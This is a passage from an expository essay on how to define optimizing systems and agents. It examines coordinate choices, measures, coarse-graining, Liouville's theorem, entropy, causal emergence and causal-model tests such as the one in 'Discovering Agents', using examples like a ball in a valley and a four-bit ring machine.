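The ball, its trajectories and the physical states in the target are the same in every row. None of the coordinates is unusual. In a valley shaped like a parabola, for example, x² is proportional to the ball's height and therefore to its potential energy. But on the logarithmic scale the target takes up half the range, which is hardly small, so the ball barely qualifies as an optimizing system. If the range extended down to 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, the target would still be 1 per cent of the length in x, but four fifths of the length in log x, or 0.3 bits. Other smooth, increasing changes of coordinate can give the target any share between 0 and 1.

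The square-root program is less sensitive to this change. The numbers a computer can represent are closer together near zero, so counting them is roughly like using a logarithmic scale. The program's target scores 33.6 bits by length and 34.6 bits by that count. The two scales differ most near zero, where the ball's target lies but √2 does not. Using the logarithm of the distance from √2 would cause the same trouble for the program as log x does for the ball.

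These scores differ because each row assumes a different measure, one that is uniform in that row's coordinate. Someone working in log x can still measure the target by its length in metres, and will then also get 6.7 bits. The score is therefore covariant once everyone shares a measure, but something other than the coordinates has to determine that measure.

Physics suggests using length as the measure for position. Up to a choice of unit, length is the only ordinary measure on a line that stays the same when everything shifts by the same amount, and the laws of motion don't favour one place over another. The logarithmic measure stays the same when every distance is multiplied by the same number. The shift symmetry is a reason to prefer length for the ball, and it can be stated without referring to optimizers, so it avoids the circularity described earlier. This reason isn't conclusive,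 since a valley does have a special place in it. It also doesn't help in choosing a measure for wealth or chemical concentrations, which people often study on logarithmic scales.

An arbitrary state space has no standard notion of size. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested putting a metric on it. This would give "near" a meaning, but someone would still have to justify the metric.

### Coordinates that keep pace with the ball

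Changing coordinates can also hide the convergence itself. Suppose the ball rolls through something thick like syrup, so that its speed is proportional to its distance from the bottom:

dx/dt = −x, which gives x(t) = x(0)e⁻ᵗ.

With time in seconds, a ball that starts at 1 metre is 6.7 mm from the bottom after five seconds, and one that starts at half a metre is 3.4 mm from it. The gap between them has shrunk from 50 cm to 3.4 mm. Now define y = xeᵗ. By the product rule,

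dy/dt = eᵗ(dx/dt) + xeᵗ = −xeᵗ + xeᵗ = 0.

In this coordinate neither ball moves, and the gap stays at 0.5. If someone pushes a ball outwards by 1 cm after five seconds, y rises by about 1.5 and stays there.

The balls still enter the target if we convert it to the y coordinate too. The condition x ≤ 0.01 becomes y ≤ 0.01eᵗ, a band that widens until it reaches each motionless ball. It reaches the ball that started at 1 metre after 4.6 seconds. But Flint's definition requires the same target set throughout, and an observer who uses y would have little reason to choose a target that keeps growing.

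The obvious response is to ban coordinates that depend on time. This doesn't work, because a clock can be part of the system. Put a stopwatch beside the valley and let s be its reading, so that ds/dt = 1. The full state is now (x, s). Relabel it as (y, s), where

y = xeˢ.

This rule does not include time explicitly and can be reversed with x = ye⁻ˢ. It also keeps y constant for each ball, as before. The target is now a fixed region of the enlarged state space, and every trajectory enters it, but the distance between two balls released together no longer shrinks.

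A stricter ban might forbid mixing the ball's variables with the stopwatch's. This would resemble Chalmers's requirement that each component have its own region of space. However, it would also exclude mixtures that scientists use all the time, such as the difference between room and street temperature and the position of a planet relative to the Sun.

A better option is to require that a relabelling multiply every distance by a factor between two fixed positive numbers, c and C. A gap that shrinks to zero in one admitted coordinate then shrinks to zero in all of them. Along one dimension, the target's score can change by at most log₂(C/c) bits. The stopwatch coordinate fails this test because its stretching factor, eˢ, grows without limit. The logarithm passes on the range from 0.0001 to 1, but only if C/c is at least 10,000, which allows scores to differ by up to 13.3 bits. The restriction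 therefore preserves convergence much better than it preserves the size of the score, and it requires agreement on a metric first.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's score counts outcomes, so it needs a measure when they are continuous, and his essay *Measuring Optimization Power* allows for one. With a measure μ, the score of a state s is

OP(s) = −log₂ [μ(states at least as good as s) / μ(all states)].

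If closer to the bottom is better, a ball that reaches the one-centimetre mark has 6.7, 13.3 or 1 bit of optimization power, depending on which row of the table supplies μ. A standard explanation of the score is that a solution has 19.9 bits if matching it would take a million random tries. *How to measure optimisation power* points out that the meaning of "a million random tries" is unclear. For the ball, someone who draws distances evenly needs 101 tries on average, while someone who draws logarithms evenly needs two.

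The score also ignores how hard the search was. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* observed that finding the highest of many peaks seems to take more power than climbing a single hill, even if random selection would do equally well in both. Another commenter explained that the score is only meant to integrate over a measure. This limit is reasonable, but it makes the choice of measure even more important.

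*Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests choosing a default probability distribution, meaning what someone expects to happen if they do nothing or take some standard action. A score of 2 bits then means that the default had a one in four chance of doing at least this well. For a robot that moves balls in a valley, people could estimate the default by observing where the balls end up without the robot. The default is harder to define for the ball alone, because there is no separate optimizer to remove. If we replace the valley with flat ground, the ball stays wherever someone puts it, so the score depends on how they choose the place.

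The default also has to leave out the optimizer, or the target stops being improbable. Suppose many balls start in the syrupy valley, spread evenly in x. At the start 1 per cent of them are in the target, after two seconds 7 per cent, after four seconds 55 per cent, and after 4.6 seconds all of them. Anyone who knows how the balls roll will expect to find them at the bottom, so the score under that person's probabilities is 0 bits.

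In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter objected that, under such a definition, someone who knew everything would find no optimizers. The reply was that the score measures how surprising the outcome would be if no optimization process were present. This reply is sound when observers are unsure whether there is an optimizer, because they already have a probability for each outcome given that there isn't one. Otherwise they need a principled way to say what would have happened without the optimizer, and another commenter argued that finding the right default is essentially the whole problem.

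### Entropy and imaginary switches

One might hope to avoid choosing a measure by asking how tightly the final states cluster. For a probability density p, the usual continuous version of this idea is *differential entropy*:

h(p) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

A lower differential entropy means a tighter cluster, but the value can be negative, and it changes with the coordinates, even with the units. If the final positions are spread evenly over the target, the entropy is −6.7 bits in metres and 3.3 bits in millimetres.

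*Relative entropy* removes this dependence by comparing p with a second density m:

D(p‖m) = ∫ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/m(x)] dx.

Relative entropy has the same value in all coordinates as long as we transform the distribution p and the base measure m together. Its value still depends on the choice of m. For the same final positions, it is 6.7 bits if m is uniform in x and 1.8 bits if m is uniform in log x.

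Observers can also inflate a score by adding variables. Adam Gleave, another AI researcher, has raised the possibility of adding dummy dimensions to the state space. Suppose we add twenty imaginary switches to the ball's description, each of which can start on or off but turns off at the next instant. This multiplies the number of starting states by about a million, but the target, with every switch off, stays the same size, so the score rises by 20 bits. A motionless rock described with the same switches would score 20 bits.

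Chalmers's strong conditionals help here because they concern what would happen if the switches were on. If nothing could turn the switches on, the extra states aren't possible states of the system, but if they were real buttons with springs, the 20 bits would describe something that actually happens.

A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, might go further and say that only one trajectory through the state space occurs, and the rest are possibilities someone has in mind. On this view, the state space lists what an observer considers possible, the measure gives that observer's expectations, and the target set is a goal some agent has chosen. The imaginary switches are excluded because no observer has a reason to consider them. Calling the ball an optimizing system is then justified if it helps the observer predict where the ball will go.

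This account makes sense for the number of bits, which changed with people's expectations throughout these examples. It is less convincing for the claim that balls from all over the valley end up at the bottom. People can test that claim by releasing balls from twenty different places, and they will see the same result even if they disagree about the measure.

### Nagel's independent variables

The ball in a valley was a problem for philosophers long before Flint wrote about it. Researchers in cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and feedback, had suggested that a system is directed towards a goal if it keeps returning to some state. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel defended a version of this view in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in lectures in 1977. He looked for *plasticity*, meaning that the system can reach the goal from different starting points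 or by different paths, and *persistence*, meaning that it adjusts when something threatens to stop it. Flint's definition uses much the same criteria.

The difficulty is that a marble in a bowl has both properties, as Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Flint accepts such a system as a weak optimizer. Nagel thought the term "goal-directed" would be superfluous if it applied to nearly every process. He therefore also required the variables that govern the system to be independent, so that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others.

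Bedau objects that Nagel doesn't make clear which variables he means, and finds a problem with each way of filling the gap:

- If any two governing variables will do, the condition admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature.
- If there must be two independent restoring forces, it admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath.
- If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones, it excludes real goal-directed systems, which work by balancing the two.

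Nagel's later version allowed for a balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a device that regulates a steam engine with spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up. With the governor disconnected, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. Bedau replies that the marble passes this test too. If the bowl shatters, the marble's displacement no longer produces a force that brings it back.

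A change of variables strengthens the objection. If we describe the marble by its displacement x and the restoring force F, the variables are not independent, because for small displacements F = −kx, where k is a constant, so each value of x allows only one value of F. If we describe it by position and velocity, the variables are independent, because a marble can pass through the same point at different speeds. Both descriptions are accurate. But if Nagel requires a description complete enough to predict the motion, he has to use the second, and then the marble meets the condition he introduced to exclude it.

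Independence also depends on what people count as a law. Nagel accepted that if the connection between the governor and the engine were itself a law of nature, the engine would no longer be goal-directed. Patrick Suppes (2012) reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel meant independence relative to the laws known at the time and regarded this as an honest admission about the state of science. The discovery of a new law could then change whether an engine counts as goal-directed, even if the engine runs exactly as before. Suppes also quotes a passage from the 1961 book in which Nagel left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. Nagel's example was falling bodies, which people before Newton regarded as goal-directed because they thought each body sought its natural place.

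Bedau concludes that the missing ingredient is benefit. A creature might keep its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The marble would move just as it would in a bowl on a table, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its behaviour would be good for the creature. If this is right, no choice of coordinates or measure could tell the two marbles apart. This doesn't mean that an observer's interest makes the difference. Bedau points out that undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and that caring where a marble ends up doesn't give the marble a goal.

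## A reversible machine seen in coarser and finer detail

A change of coordinates keeps all the information in a description, but a coarse-graining throws some of it away. The plumber who recorded only "freezing" or "not freezing" threw away too much to see what the heater does. A description can also keep too much. If we describe a closed classical system completely, down to the motion of every particle, it never converges on a smaller target, and convergence appears only once we leave some of that detail out.

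### What Liouville's theorem rules out

The complete state of N particles consists of three position coordinates and three momentum components for each particle, so it is a point in a space with 6N dimensions. Liouville's theorem is that if all the states in any region of this space evolve for the same length of time, the region they end up in has exactly the same volume as the original.

For one position q and one momentum p, the proof is short. If H(q, p) is the system's energy, the laws of motion are

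dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The rate at which a small region expands, relative to its volume, is

∂/∂q (∂H/∂p) − ∂/∂p (∂H/∂q) = 0,

because the order of differentiation makes no difference. A region can stretch in one direction and narrow in another, but it can't shrink overall.

Suppose that every state in a basin B has entered a target set T by some later time. Those states then fill a part of T as large as B, so T is at least as large as B. Flint requires the target to be small compared with the basin, and no closed classical system with a basin of finite volume can meet that requirement. If D contains the complete description, every such system fails the strict criterion, however well it withstands disturbances under other descriptions.

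The ball in syrup seemed to be an exception only because the equation dx/dt = −x leaves out the syrup. The gap between two balls shrinks steadily, but as a ball slows down, the molecules around it speed up. A complete description would show the lost differences between the balls as differences between the molecules.

Volume has a strong claim to be the right measure here because the laws of motion preserve it, though one could object that the choice is open, as it was for the ball. Another measure wouldn't help in the long run anyway. Henri Poincaré proved that if such a system stays within a finite volume, nearly every trajectory that starts in a region returns to it again and again. This applies to the part of the basin outside the target, so nearly every trajectory that starts there eventually leaves the target after reaching it. Flint's suggestion of a finite time horizon deals with these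 returns but not with the argument from volume.

The theorem poses a problem for Flint, who defines an optimizing system as physically closed and describes a computer by its atoms. His examples work because a configuration usually means the positions of atoms without their momenta, which is already a coarse-graining. Very few arrangements of the atoms in a sealed plot of land contain a full-grown tree, so the target is small. But the growing tree also releases heat, which makes the surrounding molecules move in more varied ways. A commenter on Flint's essay described a mushroom growing from spores in a closed container of soil and air. Entropy rises as the mushroom grows, so the possible states at the end vastly outnumber those at the start. Flint also suggests assuming an outside power supply, but then the system is no longer closed.

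Daniel C, who has worked on the thermodynamics of optimization with the researcher Aram Ebtekar, accepts the consequence that an agent can never make the whole world converge, only a part of it. The differences that disappear from that part must go somewhere. The agent can release them into the environment as waste heat, or measure the part and store them in its own memory. If its memory already holds a copy of the information, it can use that copy to erase the original. A small machine shows how this works.

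### Four bits in a ring

The machine has four bits, a, e₁, e₂ and e₃, arranged in a ring. At each step, every bit takes its neighbour's value:

a ← e₁, e₁ ← e₂, e₂ ← e₃, e₃ ← a.

Suppose someone wants bit a to be 0. The e bits are its surroundings and all start at 0. The table lists the bits in the order a, e₁, e₂, e₃.

| Step | a starts at 0 | a starts at 1 | a starts at 1, and someone flips it after step 1 |
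|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 000 | 1 000 | 1 000 |
| 1 | 0 000 | 0 001 | 0 001, flipped to 1 001 |
| 2 | 0 000 | 0 010 | 0 011 |
| 3 | 0 000 | 0 100 | 0 110 |
| 4 | 0 000 | 1 000 | 1 100 |

Each of the machine's 16 possible states has exactly one successor and exactly one predecessor. Any set of states therefore turns into a set of the same size, so the states never converge under the complete description. This preservation of size is the finite counterpart of Liouville's theorem.

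An observer who records only a will disagree. For this observer, a is 0 at steps 1, 2 and 3 whatever its starting value, and if someone flips it after step 1, it is back at 0 by step 2. The basin contains both values of a and the target contains one, so the machine is an optimizing system with a score of 1 bit, provided the time horizon ends before step 4, when the original 1 returns to a after travelling round the ring.

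A third observer records only the parity of the four bits, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The machine moves 1s around without adding or removing any, so its steps never change the parity. If someone flips a bit, the parity changes and the machine does not correct it.

The unwanted 1 has moved from a to e₃, and a has received a 0 from e₁. This counts as waste heat if e₃ belongs to the environment, and as storage in a memory if e₃ belongs to an agent. Erasing a with the help of a copy needs a different machine. Let m be a memory bit that always starts equal to a, and let the machine flip a whenever m is 1. The pairs (a, m) = (0, 0) and (1, 1) become (0, 0) and (0, 1). Now a is always 0, m is unchanged, and there are still two possible states.

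Like the first observer's description, the complete description implies that a will be 0 for three steps. The two starting states, 0000 and 1000, both lead into the set of eight states in which a is 0. That target is half the size of the basin when counted in values of a, but four times its size when counted in complete states. The observers therefore disagree only about whether the target is small. As with the plumber's description, the negative verdict from the complete description is poor evidence that nothing corrects a. It is a reason to apply the criterion to parts of closed systems instead of to the whole.

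### Descriptions that predict themselves

One property that might qualify a description for D without mentioning optimizers is that its present state is enough to predict its next state. This is *dynamical closure*, which mathematicians call *lumpability* when they group the states of a random process. For a deterministic machine, a coarse description f is closed if there is a rule F such that

f(next state) = F(f(present state))

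for every complete state. If the rule fails, something that the description leaves out is affecting what it records.

Parity is closed, because the next parity always equals the present one. A description that records only a is not closed, because a is 0 in both 0000 and 0100 but stays at 0 from 0000 and becomes 1 from 0100. If a starts at 1 and the e bits start at 0, the rule "the next a is 0" works for three steps and then fails. Requiring closure would therefore rule out the description that shows correction while allowing parity, which shows nothing.

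This isn't a peculiarity of parity. In any finite reversible machine, no closed description shows convergence:

1. Every group of states in the description contains at least one state, and that state has a predecessor.
2. The predecessor belongs to some group, so every group is the successor of some group.
3. Closure gives each group exactly one successor.
4. With finitely many groups, no two can then share a successor, or some group would be left without a predecessor.

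The coarse machine is therefore reversible too. If D contains only descriptions that are exactly closed from every starting state, no finite reversible machine can pass.

Physicists usually require a weaker condition. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use *Markovian* coarse-grainings, in which the probabilities of future groups depend only on the present group. The probabilities come from treating every complete state in the present group as equally likely. Such a description can converge even though the underlying laws are reversible. But the argument from volume still applies, so if every state in the basin reaches the target, the target is at least as large as the basin. A whole closed system can converge this way on equilibrium, the most disordered condition, but not on a small target. Ebtekar and Hutter also say that determining when a coarse-graining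 is even approximately Markovian is an open problem.

Another proposal, from Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?*, is to start with a set of quantities an observer can measure and divide the groups of states more finely until the description predicts its own future as well as possible. They start with observables because an observer could otherwise put all possible states into one group and correctly predict that the system will remain in it, which is a closed but uninformative description. They show that, for any starting set of observables, there is one coarsest description that predicts its own future as well as possible.

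Shalizi and Moore's procedure removes the convergence when applied to a. Predicting all future values of a requires its last four values, and these determine all four bits, since the three earlier values are now in e₁, e₂ and e₃. The procedure therefore ends at the complete description. If the observer starts with parity instead, the procedure stops immediately. Shalizi and Moore intend the choice of observables to be subjective, so they wouldn't regard this as a defect. But it means we can't use their procedure to choose observables when looking for optimizers.

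### The special start

The a bit settles at 0 only because the e bits start at 0. If all 16 states were equally likely at the start, a would be equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every step.

Thermodynamics depends on a similar condition. The microscopic laws work equally well in both directions of time, yet entropy rises towards the future. One explanation is that the universe started in a special state. Ebtekar and Hutter discuss the philosopher David Albert's version, in which the Big Bang was a typical member of some set of low-entropy states. They object that this type of argument works only once, because a later, higher-entropy state is no longer typical in the required sense, so the argument gives no reason to expect entropy to keep rising. They instead require an initial state from which later transitions keep the right statistics even after the state itself has stopped being typical.

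The four-bit machine meets this requirement only briefly. If a starts at 1, the e bits read 001 after one step and no longer satisfy the original condition, but a stays at 0 for two more steps because unused zeros remain. With a million e bits set to 0, a would stay at 0 for a million steps. The heated room also depends on a supply of this kind, since its power station burns fuel and the cold air outside carries away heat. *Defining optimization* suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory in systems that eventually spread out over all their possible states.

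The verdict may include the starting condition, since a basin is already a set of starting states, but the claim must then state that condition. "The machine keeps a at 0" is false, but "the machine keeps a at 0 for three steps if the e bits start at 0" is true for every observer, including those who record only parity and can't check it.

### Does entropy depend on the observer?

Daniel C describes optimization as a reduction in the entropy of some part of the world. The usual formula for entropy starts from probabilities pᵢ:

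H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

An observer who thinks a is equally likely to start at 0 or 1 gives it an initial entropy of 1 bit, which falls to 0 at the first step. An observer who saw that a started at 1 gives it an entropy of 0 throughout, even though a changes from the unwanted value to the wanted one.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that entropy is subjective, because it measures how little someone knows about the molecules. Shalizi and Moore reply that, on this view, "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it", which they call absurd. Jaynes could answer that the ice melts whatever anyone knows, and only the entropy assigned to it depends on knowledge. This defence is less satisfactory when entropy is supposed to measure what a system can do. Daniel C considers Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door. The demon needs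 memory to record where each molecule came from, so an almost full memory limits how much more sorting it can do, and changing our beliefs about that memory doesn't free any space.

Ebtekar and Hutter use a definition by the computer scientist Péter Gács that does without an observer's probabilities. For a group x of complete states, the algorithmic entropy is

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ v(x),

where K(x) is the group's Kolmogorov complexity and v(x) is its volume. A gas with all its particles in one corner has low entropy because a short program can specify its state. A memory full of zeros has low entropy for the same reason, so the demon's room to work no longer depends on what anyone believes.

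K still depends on the computer that runs the program, but Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that this hardly matters for large systems. Even if translating between two computers took a 12-gigabyte program, far longer than any practical one they know of, the two entropies would differ by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, while a litre of air has an entropy of several joules per kelvin. But the choice of computer can matter for a four-bit machine, as it did for the heated room.

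The definition also requires someone to fix a coarse-graining in advance. Choosing the finest possible one does not help, because in a complete classical description the usual entropy stays constant by Liouville's theorem, so there is no increase for the second law to describe. Algorithmic entropy therefore removes one kind of dependence on the observer, but someone must still choose which level to use.

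### Choosing the level with the strongest causes

One could score every level and take the best, instead of fixing the level beforehand. Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed such a method in 2013, called *causal emergence*. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises it and illustrates the idea with a thermostat. The exact state of every particle in a room would be enough to predict a reading of 20 °C, but it isn't necessary, because countless other states would produce the same reading. The room's temperature is necessary, so it is a better answer to what caused the reading.

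To score a description with n states, imagine putting the system in each state equally often and recording what comes next. *Determinism* is 1 if every state has a certain successor and 0 if the successors are completely random. *Degeneracy* is 0 if the successors are spread evenly over all the states and 1 if every state leads to the same one. One form of the score is

score = determinism − degeneracy.

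The 2013 version multiplied this by log₂ n and chose the level with the highest result. The new version omits the factor and follows a path from the finest description to coarser ones, crediting each level with what it adds to the score.

For example, suppose that eight states form two blocks of four, and each state is equally likely to jump to any of the four states in its own block. At full detail, determinism is 1/3 and degeneracy is 0, so the score is 1/3. If we treat each block as one state, each block always leads to itself and the score rises to 1. The 2013 version does not show this gain, because ⅓ × log₂ 8 and 1 × log₂ 2 are both 1 bit. Hoel uses a system of this type to argue for the revision.

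He first discards descriptions that misrepresent the underlying system. To test a coarse description, he starts the system in every possible state and checks that the description matches the behaviour of the full one over the next five steps. He doesn't think passing this test is enough, because an accurate description may still add nothing to our understanding of causes.

In the four-bit machine, the score favours everything except convergence:

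| Description | Closed? | Does it show convergence? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four bits | Yes | No | 1 |
| Parity | Yes | No | 1 |
| Number of 1s | Yes | No | 1 |
| a alone, with the e bits starting at 0 | For three steps | Yes | 0 |

Hoel's test would discard the last description, since it fails from most starting states. Even if we allow it, it gets the lowest possible score, because both values of a lead to 0, making degeneracy 1. The complete description already has the maximum score of 1, so no coarser level can improve on it. Hoel acknowledges that causal emergence vanishes when every state has one certain successor that no other state shares. He replies that most scientific models are far from this, since they contain noise and causes that share effects.

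Noise doesn't solve the problem for optimizers, because an optimizer sends many states to one. Suppose a cooling system has eight temperature bands, moves down one band a minute and then stays in the lowest. Measured over one minute, its score is 0.92, because only the two lowest bands lead to the same next band. The score falls as more bands reach the lowest within the chosen time, and over seven minutes, when they all do, it is 0.

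This is no objection to Hoel's theory as an account of causes. His score doesn't mention goals or targets, so using it to choose a level isn't circular, but it also gives no reason to expect optimization to be visible at the level it selects. *Emergence* (2025), a review of work from physics to computer science, adds that the theory needs a coarse-graining strategy beforehand. Choosing a level also doesn't locate an agent. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that the groups in the 2013 method are variables, whereas an agent is a particular pattern extended over space and time. A glider in the Game of Life, a small shape that travels across a grid of cells, is one such pattern.

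### Choosing the level with the most intelligence

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, chooses the boundary and the coarse-graining together, using a score much closer to optimization. Fagan defines a system's intelligence as

χ = W/I,

where W is the physical work that the system causes in its environment and I is the amount of information it irreversibly processes. A second score, κ, divides the same work by the information that the system processes while preserving it. Fagan calls κ "consciousness" but means only this ratio, not experience. The most meaningful description of an agent is the one that maximizes both scores.

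A description has to meet some conditions before it is scored. The environment may affect the inside only through the boundary variables, which is a form of dynamical closure. The description should also keep the distinctions that the system needs for prediction and control, and omit those that use energy without helping. Where possible, each coarse state should correspond to a *metastable basin*, a set of detailed states that the system quickly settles into and can leave only by crossing a barrier. Requiring barriers would exclude Putnam's groupings of the rock's states.

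It also assumes that a system settles into a set of states and returns to them after a small push, which already makes the system close to an optimizing system in Flint's sense. Fagan's theory can measure how efficiently such a system uses information, but it can't explain convergence without circularity if describing the system already requires it to converge.

Maximizing χ adds another difficulty. Suppose we count a system as intelligent if its best score reaches some threshold c. The highest score over D reaches c exactly when

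χ(S, d) ≥ c for at least one d in D.

This is the existential test again, so only the conditions on descriptions can exclude false positives. If one boundary maximizes χ and another maximizes κ, we also need a rule to choose between them.

The denominator I also depends on the level of detail. Fagan accepts that a closed system is reversible at the finest level and that irreversibility appears only at coarser ones. In the complete description of the four-bit machine, I is 0, so χ has no finite value. If we describe only a, its old value disappears at the first step, and I is 1 bit when both values were equally likely. The machine is the same in both descriptions, but only the coarser one gives a possible nonzero denominator for measuring its intelligence.

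The work W is just as hard to separate from what the theory is supposed to find. Fagan's main formula counts all the work that a system's actions set off, whether or not it serves a purpose. A pebble that starts an avalanche would seem to score very highly, because it releases a lot of energy while processing almost no information. Fagan also offers a version that counts only work towards a goal, which would exclude the pebble unless someone wanted an avalanche. But this version relies on "externally specified goals", so whoever applies it must already know what the system is supposed to aim for.

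## Agents in causal models and the choice of variables

An experimenter can often find out what a system aims for by changing the world and seeing whether the system changes its behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal test on this idea. Unlike Fagan's theory, the test doesn't require anyone to specify the goal in advance. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

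This test is stricter than Flint's definition, under which the heated room is an optimizing system. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the air got cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Whether something passes the test therefore already depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn.

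### Mechanisms as variables

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. An *intervention* sets a variable's value from outside, overriding its usual causes.

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses a direction, the direction influences the square it reaches, and the square influences whether it gets some cheese:

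direction → position → cheese.

The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and one that heads left gets it with probability 0.3.

Kenton and colleagues then give each variable a second node, its *mechanism variable*, which represents how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism is p for position, q for cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for direction. If someone changes q to 0.1, heading left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will switch. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the direction's mechanism. The mouse has time to learn because an intervention on a mechanism lasts over many trials.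 An intervention on an ordinary variable affects only a single trial, so the mouse can't revise its rule in response.

The procedure for finding agents has four steps:

1. Hold every variable fixed except X and Y. Change Y, and draw an arrow from Y to X if X responds. Do this for every pair, including mechanisms.
2. For each arrow from Y's mechanism to X's mechanism, make everything downstream of Y ignore Y. If X's mechanism still responds, Y matters for its own sake and not just as a means to something else.
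3. Now make everything downstream of X ignore X. If the response stops, X was adapting because of its consequences.
4. Call the arrow *terminal* if it passes both checks. X is then a decision and Y is a utility, meaning something the decision aims at. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to one agent.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism passes both checks. The arrow from the ice's mechanism fails the check in step 2, because if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the floor is. So direction is a decision, cheese is its utility, and position is neither a decision nor a utility.

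Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions influence its own utilities, and it shares no utility with another agent.
- Agents always choose the best decision rule available, whatever experimenters do to the mechanisms.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch rules without a reason.
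- Terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
- Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The first assumption excludes the case where a robot and a human share one utility, in which the procedure wrongly merges them into a single agent. The fourth, which is the most important for the invariance criterion, is that only decisions adapt in this way, so the theorem can't show that the procedure never mistakes a non-agent for an agent. The theorem also takes the list of variables as given.

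### A thermometer described four ways

Another example in the paper shows what happens when the list changes. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not.

Suppose a modeller includes all three variables. If people start measuring temperature on a different scale, the mechanism for correctness changes, and the designer draws a different blueprint. The arrow from the mechanism for correctness to the mechanism for the blueprint passes both checks. The designer would also respond if the workshop began to interpret blueprints differently, but not if the thermometer no longer affected correctness. The blueprint is therefore a decision and correctness is its utility.

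A second modeller leaves out the blueprint. The thermometer's mechanism was the workshop's rule for turning blueprints into thermometers, but in this model it is just the probability of each kind of thermometer. That probability changes when the scale changes, so the thermometer becomes the decision. A third modeller keeps the blueprint but leaves out correctness. Nothing in this model is downstream of the thermometer, so the designer's response to the workshop passes both checks and the thermometer becomes the utility.

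| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |
| Thermometer | None | None |

The last row isn't in the paper but follows from the procedure, since a lone mechanism has no other mechanism to respond to.

In the first three rows, the labels change by a rule. If a utility is missing, the variables that directly influence it become utilities, and if a decision is missing, the variables it directly influences become decisions. This is close to the covariance of velocity between the train and the platform. But the last row contains no agent, so if D includes every selection of variables, the designer fails the strict criterion.

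The number of agents can also depend on the choice of variables. In *actor-critic* learning, a program called the actor chooses actions using ratings from another program, the critic, which tries to predict the reward. With all the variables included, the procedure finds two agents, because the actor aims for high ratings from the critic and the critic aims to make its ratings accurate. A model with fewer variables contains one agent, which tries to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

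They write that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent", and that the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether the procedure finds agents. Abel and colleagues use this result to argue that agency is relative to a frame. In an essay for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he can still walk around his garden.

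Even the decision to call something a mechanism can affect the result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that essentially the same model of a mouse can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. This is a more serious problem than the thermometer example, because the two versions don't differ in what they leave out.

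### Can interventions select the variables?

A requirement that people can intervene on the variables would suit the invariance criterion, because it can be stated without referring to optimizers. In a 2016 paper, *The Problem of Variable Choice*, the philosopher James Woodward defended several criteria of this kind. Variables should be clear targets for intervention, it should be possible to set each one independently of the others, and setting one should have unambiguous effects. Total cholesterol is a standard example of a variable with ambiguous effects. It combines types of cholesterol that affect heart disease differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type rises.

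Kenton and colleagues similarly advise that it should be clear how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism, that a variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and that no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. They also recommend variables that represent aspects of the environment "that we are concerned with", which again makes the choice depend on human interests.

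Woodward's criteria work well for some awkward descriptions of the heater. Suppose an observer records whether the heater is on and how much warmer the room is than the street. Someone could increase that difference by warming the room, which would turn the heater off, or by cooling the street, which would make the heater run more. Increasing the difference therefore has an ambiguous effect on the heater, so the difference is a poor variable. "Not freezing" is a poor variable for the same reason, since the heater is on at 6 °C and off at 30 °C. But this ambiguity appears only if the description also includes the heater, so a plumber who records only whether the room is freezing will find that "not freezing" reliably leads to "not freezing".

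The criteria don't settle the thermometer example either. If the blueprint, the thermometer and correctness are all clear targets that people can set independently, they still are when a modeller leaves one out.

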